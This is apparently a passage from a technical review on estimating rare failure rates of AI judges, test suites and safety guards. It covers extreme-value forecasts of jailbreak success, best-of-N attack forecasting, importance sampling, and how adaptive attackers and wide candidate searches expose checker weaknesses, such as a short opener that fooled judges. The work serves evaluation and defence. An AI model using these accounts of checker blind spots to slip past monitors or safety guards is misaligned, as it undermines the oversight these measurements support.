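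Xin counted wrongly rejected answers as well as wrongly accepted ones, so the correlation for false acceptances alone could be different. It's also unclear how much of the correlation comes from some problems being harder than others. This doesn't affect the width of the bound, because repeated answers to one problem add little information about other problems, whatever the cause. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) also reports strong correlation between repeated AI judgements of the same item in every setting examined, with seven open-weight models.

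Developers can avoid most of this problem by testing one answer per question, or by resampling whole questions when they calculate the interval. They should at least report what they counted. For the Claude 2 result, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and counted four prompts as failures. It did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. That number is more relevant, because a user who sends a prompt gets one response.

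### Errors in the ground truth

Some of the "wrong" answers in a test set are actually right. Let *e* be the share of such mislabelled answers and *c* the rate at which the checker accepts right answers. The measured false-acceptance rate is then

(1 − *e*)*f* + *ec*.

A perfect checker has *f* = 0 and *c* = 1, so its measured rate is *e*. A developer can't demonstrate a rate below *e* without correcting the labels, however large the sample. This minimum can be high. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Zhu and Kang built a set of supposedly wrong answers from a model's mistakes. 16.4% of them turned out to be right, so a perfect checker would have seemed to accept about one wrong answer in six.

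Label errors matter more as checkers improve. If 1% of the labels are mistaken and the checker accepts every right answer, mislabelled answers make up 9% of the apparent false acceptances when *f* is 10%, half of them when *f* is 1%, and 91% when *f* is 0.1%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) describes a similar effect in image recognition, where researchers build harder benchmarks by keeping only the images that current models get wrong. Each time the share of remaining images halved, the rate of wrong labels among them rose by a factor of about 1.4. In one such benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the images taken from the older ImageNet collection had no correct label among the accepted answers. But another benchmark, ImageNet-A, had no more label errors than ImageNet itself.

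False acceptances are usually few, so developers can recheck all of them by hand. Zhang did this for 2,821 programs that had passed the original Python tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed 1,342 of them (47.57%) as mistakes. Most of the others had failed because the extra tests were faulty, used invalid inputs, required a different convention or ran out of time. Zhang's estimate fell from 68.84% as the rules for excusing a program became more complete. The final estimate has a wide 95% interval, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because programs for the same problem tend to share a fault. Treating the programs as independent would have given a misleadingly narrow range of about 46% to 49%.

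When there are too many outputs to recheck, testers can correct the rate statistically. Suppose an AI judge labels the outputs, flagging a share *q*₁ of the harmful ones and correctly clearing a share *q*₀ of the harmless ones. If it flags a share *p* of all outputs, the estimated share that is really harmful is

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply this formula and estimate *q*₀ and *q*₁ from a calibration set with trusted labels. The formula works well for common errors but needs extremely precise calibration for rare ones. If the judge flags 1.2% of outputs, with *q*₁ = 90% and *q*₀ = 99%, the estimate is 0.22%. If *q*₀ is actually 98.8%, the estimate should be zero.

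The correction can't account for harm that the judge never flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with customer-transaction agents in which an AI judge reported no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. In such a case *p* = 0, and the formula gives zero or a negative number. A judge that misses most failures also weakens the zero-failure bound. If it flags only a fifth of harmful responses, then with no failures flagged on 520 prompts, the upper bound on the true rate is 2.9%, five times the usual bound.

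### Why the bound covers only one source

Even a large sample of independent answers with perfect labels bounds the failure rate only for the source it came from. Kaur gives the extreme case, in which all the failures lie in a region that the test distribution almost never reaches but users or attackers reach almost every time. The test would then find no failures even though the system would fail constantly in use.

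Kaur also compared AdvBench and another public suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 questions that people had sent to chatbots, to see how closely the suites resemble real use. By two measures of text similarity, the suites' prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. But the real questions were mostly ordinary ones, so the comparison shows little about how closely the suites resemble real attacks. Kaur notes that no large public collection of real attacks exists.

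Earlier work on image classifiers had the same limitation. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, used random sampling to bound the share of small changes to an image that would make a network misclassify it. They warn that this share differs from the size of the smallest harmful change, which is what an attacker looks for. A network that misclassifies fewer of the changed images than another can still be fooled by a smaller change.

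In their experiments, though, the largest change at which bad inputs remained very rare correlated strongly with the size of change that prominent attacks needed to succeed. Random tests may therefore help rank similar systems by how hard they are to attack, even though the tests can't show that an attack will fail. But precise estimates can require many samples. Baluta and colleagues calculate that a straightforward method would need over 55 million samples to distinguish a rate of 10% from 10.1% with 99% confidence, although their own algorithms usually need far fewer.

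### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch

The source of wrong answers changes whenever a developer upgrades the model. The earlier figures for this effect come from one checker in *Variation in Verification*, Qwen2.5-72B, which judged maths solutions without seeing the right answers. It rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

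The comparison used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so the trend isn't simply due to stronger models failing on different problems. The trend appeared for nearly all of the 15 checkers, in mathematics, factual knowledge and verbal reasoning. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious slips. Strong models tended to make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

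Test suites show a similar trend. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) used the original tests from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, as the checker and a much larger set of tests as ground truth. Across 17 models, the false-acceptance rate was strongly correlated with ability, rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both models are old, so the rate for current ones could be higher.

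Iyengar presents this as a replication of *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) and reuses its data. But that paper measures a different quantity, the share of passing programs that are wrong, and finds that it falls as models get stronger. Both results can be true. Suppose a weak model is right 5% of the time, a strong one is right 90% of the time, and every right program passes. With Iyengar's false-acceptance rates, about 22% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's wrong programs are much more likely to pass, but it writes so many fewer of them that its passing programs are more likely to be right.

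Ground-truth errors could explain part of the rise from 1.5% to 31%. A strong model writes few incorrect programs, so correct programs that the larger test set rejects by mistake make up a larger share of its apparent failures. These programs would usually pass the original tests, so they would count as false acceptances. Zhang found many such cases in a similar set of problems, but Iyengar didn't recheck the programs by hand.

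For checkers that give a score, developers may be able to correct for the change of model. Iyengar used 19 reward models, which score answers by quality, to compare wrong maths answers from two Llama models. At a fixed passing score, 16 of the 19 passed the stronger model's wrong answers more often than the weaker model's. After Iyengar reset the passing score for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only nine did, which is what chance would produce. This correction requires labelled answers from the new model, and it can't be used with a pass-or-fail test suite, which has no score to adjust.

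A bound that a developer measured on one model's mistakes may not hold for the next model. Almost all the error rates in Gupta and Joshi's review come from fixed sets of outputs, but a model changes during training. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the checker on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

### The limits of testing in safety-critical software

Aviation engineers faced the problem of verifying very low failure rates long before AI developers did. The usual target for an airliner's most critical functions is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no realistic amount of testing could demonstrate such a rate. By the rule of three, it would take three billion hours without a failure, which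 is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on 1,000 machines running at once.

Butler and Finelli also considered having several teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. This would give extremely low failure rates if the versions failed independently, but showing that they do would take as much testing as showing that a single program is reliable enough. The same difficulty applies to panels of AI judges.

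Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). A Bayesian starts with beliefs about the failure rate, called a prior, and updates them with the test results. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after *n* clean tests the chance that the next *n* will also be clean is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or about one half. A developer with this prior whose checker has rejected 520 wrong answers in a row should put the chance of at least one false acceptance in the next 520 at about 50%. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who is confident of an extremely low failure rate after a feasible amount of testing must have had strong reasons to expect it beforehand.

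Tests that find no failures do little to distinguish one low failure rate from another. In Kaur's example, someone who considers rates of 0.1% and 0.05% equally likely runs 520 tests without a failure, which lowers the odds of the higher rate from 1 to 0.77. Whether that is enough evidence to act on depends on how harmful a mistake would be, and Kaur proposes a formal threshold for this decision.

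Later Bayesian work tried to use engineers' reasons for confidence before testing begins. In *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013), Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo considered software that might have no faults at all, perhaps because it is simple and its designers have checked it thoroughly. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure of this before testing. After *n* clean tests, the chance that the next *n* will also be clean is at least 97%, whatever the engineer believes about the failure rate if there are faults. The chance that the software never fails is at least 90%. If the engineer is only 50% sure beforehand, the figures are 83% and 50%. Testing alone couldn't justify such long-term confidence, so most of it comes from the engineer's prior belief.

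This reply could help with a short, handwritten checker such as the one for greatest common divisors, where a developer might reasonably be 90% sure that the code has no faults. It helps little with an AI judge, because nobody has good grounds for believing that a large neural network never accepts a wrong answer. These calculations also assume that the tests resemble the conditions of use. Engineers can sometimes defend this assumption for aircraft software, because the weather doesn't depend on the software's faults, but an attacker deliberately searches for inputs that make a checker fail.

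## Forecasting attacks too rare to appear in testing

When 1,000 tests produce no false acceptances, the rule of three still allows a failure rate as high as about one in 330. A guard with that rate would fail about three million times in a billion harmful requests. Developers can't run billions of tests, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate how often rarer failures occur from far fewer tests.

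One approach measures how close each test came to failing and extends the trend. Another models how quickly repeated attempts succeed. A third samples more heavily where failures are likely, then corrects for the oversampling. Most of this work counts harmful outputs from a language model, but the same calculations apply to any checker if false acceptances are counted instead.

### Extending the tail

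An ordinary test records only whether an attack worked. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each query by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when sent that query once. A query that works once in 1,000 tries would almost certainly look safe in a single test.

The highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to grow with the size of the set, because a larger set is more likely to include an unusually effective query. To forecast this growth, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

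ψ = −log(−log *p*),

which rises with *p*. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the logarithm of *S* is close to a straight line at high scores for many kinds of distribution:

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting *S* to 1/*n* then gives the score that one query in *n* should exceed,

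ψ*ₙ* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*,

and exp(−exp(−ψ*ₙ*)) converts it back to a probability.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On the fitted line, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. This gives a forecast of about 0.2% for the best query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the best in 100,000. An attacker who found that last query would need about 60 tries with it on average.

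The main experiments used requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. A forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release an unsafe system, and the baseline was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the fitted line.

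The errors vary widely around the average. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If this figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

To measure so many small probabilities with little computation, the researchers mostly calculated how likely the model was to give one specific harmful sentence. This misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 queries, they sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for telltale keywords. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but they limited the test to substances for which no query in a set of 100 had worked more than half the time.

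Like repeated attempts, many queries that would not individually worry a tester can add up to a serious risk. If someone sends 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of working, the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test set. They expect the line to continue to billions of queries but lacked the resources to check. A line through ten points is also sensitive to which queries are in the test set, and it can't predict a sudden jump, such as the one caused by using the secret key to Goldwasser and colleagues' signature backdoor.

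Some checkers don't produce near misses. A deterministic test suite accepts a particular patch either every time or never, so the elicitation probability is 1 or 0. A developer could instead estimate how often a given attack prompt leads a model to write a wrong patch that passes, since the same prompt can produce different patches.

### Repeated attempts on the same task

An attacker can also keep trying the same task. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how often at least one of *N* attempts will succeed. Every attempt counts, unlike in best-of-*N* selection that uses a checker's score to choose one answer.

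If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability θ, all *N* attempts fail with probability (1 − θ)^*N*. Some tasks are easier to attack than others, so Feng and colleagues assume that θ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose height is proportional to θ^(α−1)(1 − θ)^(β−1). Multiplying this by (1 − θ)^*N* simply replaces β with β + *N*. The average chance of success within *N* tries is therefore

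1 − B(α, β + *N*)/B(α, β) ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] *N*^(−α),

where B is the constant that makes the area under the curve equal 1 and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The approximation works well for large *N*.

The table uses α = 0.4 and β = 4, values Feng and colleagues chose for a simulation. It compares the resulting mixture of tasks with a set of equally difficult tasks that has the same average success rate.

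| Attempts per task | Tasks beaten if all are equally difficult | Tasks beaten if difficulty varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 61.4% | 40.7% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 73.6% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 89.4% |

Most early successes come from a few vulnerable tasks. In the mixed set, only 15% of tasks have a success rate above 20%, but they account for 56% of first-attempt successes. The attacker beats nearly all of these tasks within about 20 tries. After that, growth in the share of tasks beaten depends on the resistant tasks, including the 12% with success rates below one in 1,000. The value of α largely determines how many tasks are this resistant, so it controls how quickly the attacker beats the remaining tasks.

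Feng and colleagues' method, SABER, estimates α from a modest number of attempts, *n*, on every task. If the attacker has beaten a share *sₙ* of the tasks by then, the forecast for *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *sₙ*)(*n*/*N*)^α.

In the example, 26.4% of tasks remain unbeaten after 100 attempts. Multiplying this by (100/1,000)^0.4, or about 0.4, gives a forecast of 10.5% after 1,000 attempts, close to the true figure of 10.6%.

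SABER was tested on 159 harmful requests, using three attack methods, two target models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, it forecast the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes that each request's observed success rate is its true one, had an average error of 12.04 points. It forecasts too low because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. Nine of SABER's 12 forecasts were also too low, the worst by six points.

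A single-attempt test can rank attacks in the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write adversarial text did better on the first attempt than random changes to letters and capitalisation, but by the fifteenth attempt the random changes had overtaken it.

SABER's accuracy over a tenfold extension doesn't guarantee accuracy over a ten-thousandfold one. Under the Beta distribution, every task has some chance of success, so the forecast always approaches 100% as attempts increase, even if some tasks are in fact impossible. The data can't show whether any are, because a task with a success rate of one in 1,000 would have no successes in 100 attempts about 90% of the time, and would then look the same as an impossible task.

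Errors by the judge that labels the responses also accumulate over repeated attempts. If it wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, then after 1,000 attempts per task it will have flagged at least one response on about 63% of tasks, even if the target model never does anything harmful. When Feng and colleagues attacked Llama-3.1-8B with random text changes, one of their two judges counted the attack as successful on 97.6% of requests after 1,000 attempts, and the other on 88.0%.

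### Sampling where failures are likely

Importance sampling estimates a small probability directly, without assuming that a curve continues. Suppose inputs normally come from a distribution *p*. A tester draws *n* inputs from another distribution, *q*, that produces more failures, and corrects for the change by weighting each one:

estimate = (1/*n*) Σ *c*(*xᵢ*) *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*),

where *c* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

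The checker in the earlier toy case accepts ten of a million possible wrong answers. If a tester knows a set of 1,000 answers that includes all ten and draws only from that set, about 1% of the draws will be false acceptances. Each answer in the set is 1,000 times more likely under *q* than under *p*, so the weight is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.001%, which is correct. A thousand draws will find about ten false acceptances, whereas random sampling would need about a million draws to find as many.

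A good *q* is hard to find when failures are too rare to learn from. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind study of simulated driving and walking, used earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often. The researchers trained a predictor *f*(*x*) on those failures to estimate the chance of failure from starting condition *x*. They then sampled in proportion to *p*(*x*)√*f*(*x*), which would give the most precise estimate if the predictor were perfect.

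For the walking agent, random testing needed a median of 110,000 episodes to find a failure, while a search guided by the predictor needed 33. The median reduction in episodes was about 3,100-fold for walking and 198-fold for driving. Uesato and colleagues warn that the guided search works only if the final agent's failures are related to those of earlier agents.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, created a benchmark for estimating low probabilities in language models. They took three very small models and eight kinds of random text, and asked how often each model would rank a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. The correct answers, which they established with about 4.3 billion (2^32) samples, ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 model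 calls.

Importance sampling did best. One of the methods it beat splits the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to an output) into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them into billions of artificial samples, without searching for examples of the rare output. Wu and Hilton still see promise in methods that don't search, because searching can be hopeless. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

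Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) moved from single tokens to whole responses in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They made an unsafe version of the target model by adjusting its activations, sampled responses from it, and weighted them by how likely the original model was to produce them. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester usually can't apply it to a commercial system.

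Angell and colleagues also showed how much ordinary tests can miss. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of 313 requests when it produced only its most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, their judge flagged at least one as harmful for 74% of the requests. Some of their importance-sampling estimates, including one of five in a trillion, are far too low to check with these samples.

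### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting breaks one very unlikely event into several less unlikely ones. It requires a score *s* that measures how close an input is to causing a failure, and a series of rising thresholds *L*₁, *L*₂, …, *L_K*, the last of which is failure itself. The probability of failure is then

P(*s* ≥ *L*₁) × P(*s* ≥ *L*₂ | *s* ≥ *L*₁) × … × P(*s* ≥ *L_K* | *s* ≥ *L*₍*K*−1₎).

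The tester starts with, say, 1,000 random inputs and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. The tester then makes a new set of 1,000 by copying these and changing the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a score below the lowest of the original 100. Each stage keeps one input in ten, so after nine stages the tester has reached events with a probability of one in a billion.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to image classifiers. Images suit the method because a tester can change a pixel slightly, whereas replacing a word can change a sentence's whole meaning. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) therefore changed a language model's activations instead of its input text. The score was the gap between the target token and its strongest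 competitor.

Parulekar and Liu also re-examined Wu and Hilton's benchmark, for the same probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. The importance-sampling methods often found no example of the rarest outputs and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is infinite for such an estimate, so they had adjusted every method's results with a formula fitted to the correct answers, which a developer estimating an unknown probability wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu replaced this measure with one that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise estimates that are too low.

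The best method depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized relative to overestimates. When the penalties were about equal, splitting had the lowest loss on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, the method that recombines activations did best because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a guard might reasonably prefer overestimates, although a method that is reliably too high could also lead the developer to block a safe release.

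Even the benchmark's correct answers are uncertain at the lowest rates. An event with a probability of one in a billion should occur about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so the standard error is nearly half the estimate. Parulekar and Liu's method may also find activations that no actual text produces. They offer their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certified bounds.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids artificial activations by splitting partly written responses. At intervals, the method groups the partial responses, makes more copies of those in sparsely filled groups and adjusts the weights to compensate. The paper proves that the estimate is unbiased (equal to the true probability on average over many runs) however the groups are formed.

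A single run can still be unreliable despite that guarantee. For a toxic continuation with a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000, random grouping gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs. Grouping first by the model's activations and later by a toxicity score reduced that to between 3% and 9%. But even with the best of these groupings, the typical variation between runs was larger than the probability being estimated.

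### When the search misses a kind of failure

Importance sampling can also find many failures of one kind, miss a more common kind, and give a precise estimate that is much too low. This error is harder to notice than an estimate of zero, which at least gives the tester a reason to suspect that something may be wrong. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that such an underestimate can occur in a very simple system.

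Suppose a system's input is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails if the number is above 4 or below −3. A tester knows only about the failures above 4, so they sample from a bell curve centred on 4. About half of the samples are failures, and the weighted estimate settles at 3.2 in 100,000. With 10,000 samples, its apparent standard error is only about 2%.

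The true probability is about 138 in 100,000, or 44 times higher, because most failures are below −3. The tester would see one of those about once in a trillion samples. Its enormous weight would correct the estimate, so the method is still unbiased in theory. But without such a sample, the usual measures of precision would not reveal the error, and taking ten times as many samples would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

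The same thing could easily happen with an AI judge. A tester might train a model to write long, plausible but wrong proofs and use it as *q*. The model would almost never reply with only "Thought process:", the opener that fooled many judges in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The tester would get a good estimate of how often plausible proofs fool the judge but learn nothing about the short reply.

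Liu and colleagues measured a milder version of this problem. They set up two importance-sampling methods to find very toxic stories, and both estimated the probability of such a story to within 8%. When they reused the same samples with a broader definition of toxicity, both estimates were about 60% too low, because the samples contained too few of the stories that only the broader definition covered. Their own method was within 15% because it had drawn every continuation from the original model, so its samples were less narrowly concentrated on the first definition.

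Splitting can miss failures too. If the inputs that lead to one kind of failure score low until just before the failure, the tester discards them in the early stages. Arief and colleagues say that splitting therefore carries the same risk of an undetected underestimate as importance sampling.

Their remedy is to aim for an upper bound instead of an exact estimate. They train a classifier on the samples to enclose all the failures, even if it also encloses some safe inputs, and then estimate the probability of the enclosed region. The region is guaranteed to contain every failure only under a geometric condition, roughly that making an input more extreme never turns a failure back into a safe input. This may hold for some driving situations, such as another car pulling out at a shorter distance. The condition has no obvious equivalent for text, where adding one word to a successful attack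 can make it fail. A longer version of the work, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), repeats the warning about undetected underestimates.

### Attackers who learn from failure

Each of these methods assumes a fixed source of attacks. Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution, SABER assumes independent attempts with an unchanging success rate, and importance sampling and splitting estimate a probability under a stated *p*. The extrapolations also assume that the tail continues in the fitted shape. An attacker who learns from failures can violate all of these assumptions.

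A tail forecast applies to the queries the developer measured, but an attacker can change them. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways each. One request had an estimated success rate of about one in a million against the model Phi-4, while its most successful rewording had a rate of 19%. An attacker who rewords a query after each refusal and builds on the versions that come closest to succeeding will soon have queries much more likely to succeed than those the developer measured.

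Angell and colleagues accurately forecast the worst of these rewordings after measuring 30% of them. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the unmeasured ones were probably very similar to ones they had measured. Their result supports forecasts for more queries of the same kind, but not for a new kind of attack.

Learning changes a repeated-attempts forecast even more. Suppose an attacker starts with a success rate of one in 1,000 on a resistant task. If attempts are independent, the chance of success within 500 tries is 39%. If the attacker learns enough to double the rate after every 100 failures, the chance is 96%. A trick that works on one task may also work on others, so a single success could make many resistant tasks easy. SABER can't predict this change from the first 100 attempts if the attacker hasn't yet found the trick.

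Even an exact estimate from importance sampling or splitting can be the wrong number to use when someone may be trying to cause a failure. Uesato and colleagues' walking agent failed about once in 110,000 random starts, but a guided search found a failure in about 33 attempts. The low failure rate describes how the agent copes with chance events. A deliberate attacker would behave like the guided search, so the number of guided attempts is better evidence about that threat, although a more skilled attacker might need even fewer.

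High forecasts are therefore more informative than low ones. If SABER correctly predicts that an attacker with no ability to learn will beat 90% of tasks within 1,000 attempts, a developer has enough reason not to rely on the guard against persistent attackers, but a forecast of 1% wouldn't justify relying on it. Low forecasts are more useful for estimating accidental failures among ordinary users, who mostly aren't searching for a weakness, provided that the test queries resemble theirs.

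Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast after release by tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic. The forecast would then not have to extrapolate as far, and the tracking could show that attackers are getting closer before one succeeds. It would not give any warning of an attack that works the first time anyone tries it.

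## Checkers that choose among many candidates

A checker can face something like an attack even when nobody is trying to fool it. Developers often have a model produce many candidate answers to one task and use a checker to choose which to deliver. The checker rejects the wrong answers it detects, so any wrong answer that survives is one it has misjudged. Each extra candidate is another chance to produce such an answer.

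### Resampling until something passes

The simplest method is to sample answers until the checker accepts one. Let *p* be the model's accuracy on the task, *f* the checker's false-acceptance rate and *t* its true-acceptance rate, the share of right answers it accepts. A sample is right and accepted with probability *pt*, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. The share of wrong answers among those accepted is therefore

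(1 − *p*)*f* / ((1 − *p*)*f* + *pt*).

Suppose the checker accepts 2% of wrong answers (*f*) and 90% of right ones (*t*). If the model is right half the time, about 2% of the accepted answers are wrong. That share rises to about 17% if the model is right 10% of the time, and to 69% if it is right 1% of the time. The checker is the same in all three cases, but a weaker model gives it more wrong answers for every right one.

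A larger budget doesn't change this share, but it does mean that more tasks end in a wrong answer, because fewer end with no answer at all. Iyengar shows that the chance of delivering a right answer within *N* samples is (*pt*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*), where *s* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* is the chance that any one sample passes. For the model that is right 10% of the time, this gives:

| Samples allowed | Right answer delivered | Wrong answer delivered | Nothing accepted |
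|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 2% | 89% |
| 10 | 57% | 11% | 32% |
| 100 | 83% | 17% | under 0.01% |

With 100 samples, a checker that accepts only one wrong answer in 50 lets a wrong answer through on one task in six.

Stroebl and colleagues identified this limit in 2024, using the HumanEval data that Iyengar later reused and similar data from MBPP, another set of simple Python problems. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's passing programs are, the weak model can't catch up, however many programs it samples. Many of the weaker models they tested could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

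The limit gets worse when tasks differ in difficulty. The model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts are mostly on hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with an example based on Llama 3.1 8B, in which the model is 87% accurate on the 58% of tasks that are easy and 13% accurate on the rest. The checker accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program that passes on the first attempt then has a 16% chance of being wrong, compared with 42% on the second attempt and 58% on the third.

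Stopping early can therefore be best even if computing costs nothing. With these figures, if a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the developer should stop after two attempts. If it does ten times as much harm, the developer shouldn't use the model at all. In the experiments, when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. The share of wrong programs rose much more slowly for some model families than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

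Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, express the same limit in terms of the gap between *t* and *f*. If the gap is zero, the checker accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and resampling does not change the model's error rate.

Asking more judges helps only if *f* falls relative to *t*. Iyengar tested eight AI judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, and found that a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of them. Replacing one randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine random calls raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The share of tasks solved hardly changed. On graduate-level science questions, where fewer wrong answers fooled most of the judges, nine calls cut false acceptances by a quarter. With 64 candidates per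 question, they raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points.

### Choosing the highest score

Many checkers give each answer a score, and the developer delivers the candidate with the highest one. This is called best-of-*N* selection, where *N* is the width of the search. As *N* grows, the winner comes from a smaller region at the top of the score range. About 8% of winners are in the top 1% of scores when there are eight candidates, compared with 63% when there are 100.

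A rare mistake among the highest-scoring answers can decide almost every outcome once the checker chooses among enough candidates. Suppose a model is right half the time, and a checker scores every right answer above every wrong one, except that one kind of wrong answer gets the highest score of all. This kind makes up one in 1,000 of the model's answers.

| Candidates | Accuracy with a perfect checker | Accuracy with the flawed checker |
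|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 74.9% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| 100 | 100% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 100% | under 0.01% |

A developer who tested up to eight candidates would see accuracy rise to almost 99% and would need a large test to tell the checker from a perfect one.

Learned scorers make mistakes near the top of their rankings. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) found that they over-rate programs that look right but contain a basic slip, such as using the wrong division operator. Among faulty programs that a lightweight preliminary filter could catch, the scorers ranked them about 31 places too high on average. In tests of a model that controls a robot, *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (2026) found that the selection method available in practice did worse than choosing at random.

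Checkers can also differ in how much they gain from having more candidates to choose from. *SWE-World* (2026) compared three checkers on patches that the same coding agent wrote for SWE-bench Verified. The paper's own checker raised the share of solved tasks from 55.0% with one candidate to 68.2% with eight, improving at every step. Another stopped improving at about five candidates, and the third fluctuated after three. Both finished at just over 59%.

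A checker's agreement with human or reference scores across a whole dataset is a poor guide to how well it will choose among candidates. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, which many developers would find acceptable. But choosing by those scores gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect selector would have given.

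Most of the agreement came from differences between prompts, since some prompts drew better responses than others from every model. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and the judge gave both responses the same score in about two-thirds of comparisons. In a test with two candidates per prompt, asking the judge to compare the responses directly achieved 61% of the possible improvement, up from 21%.

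### Why small searches don't predict large ones

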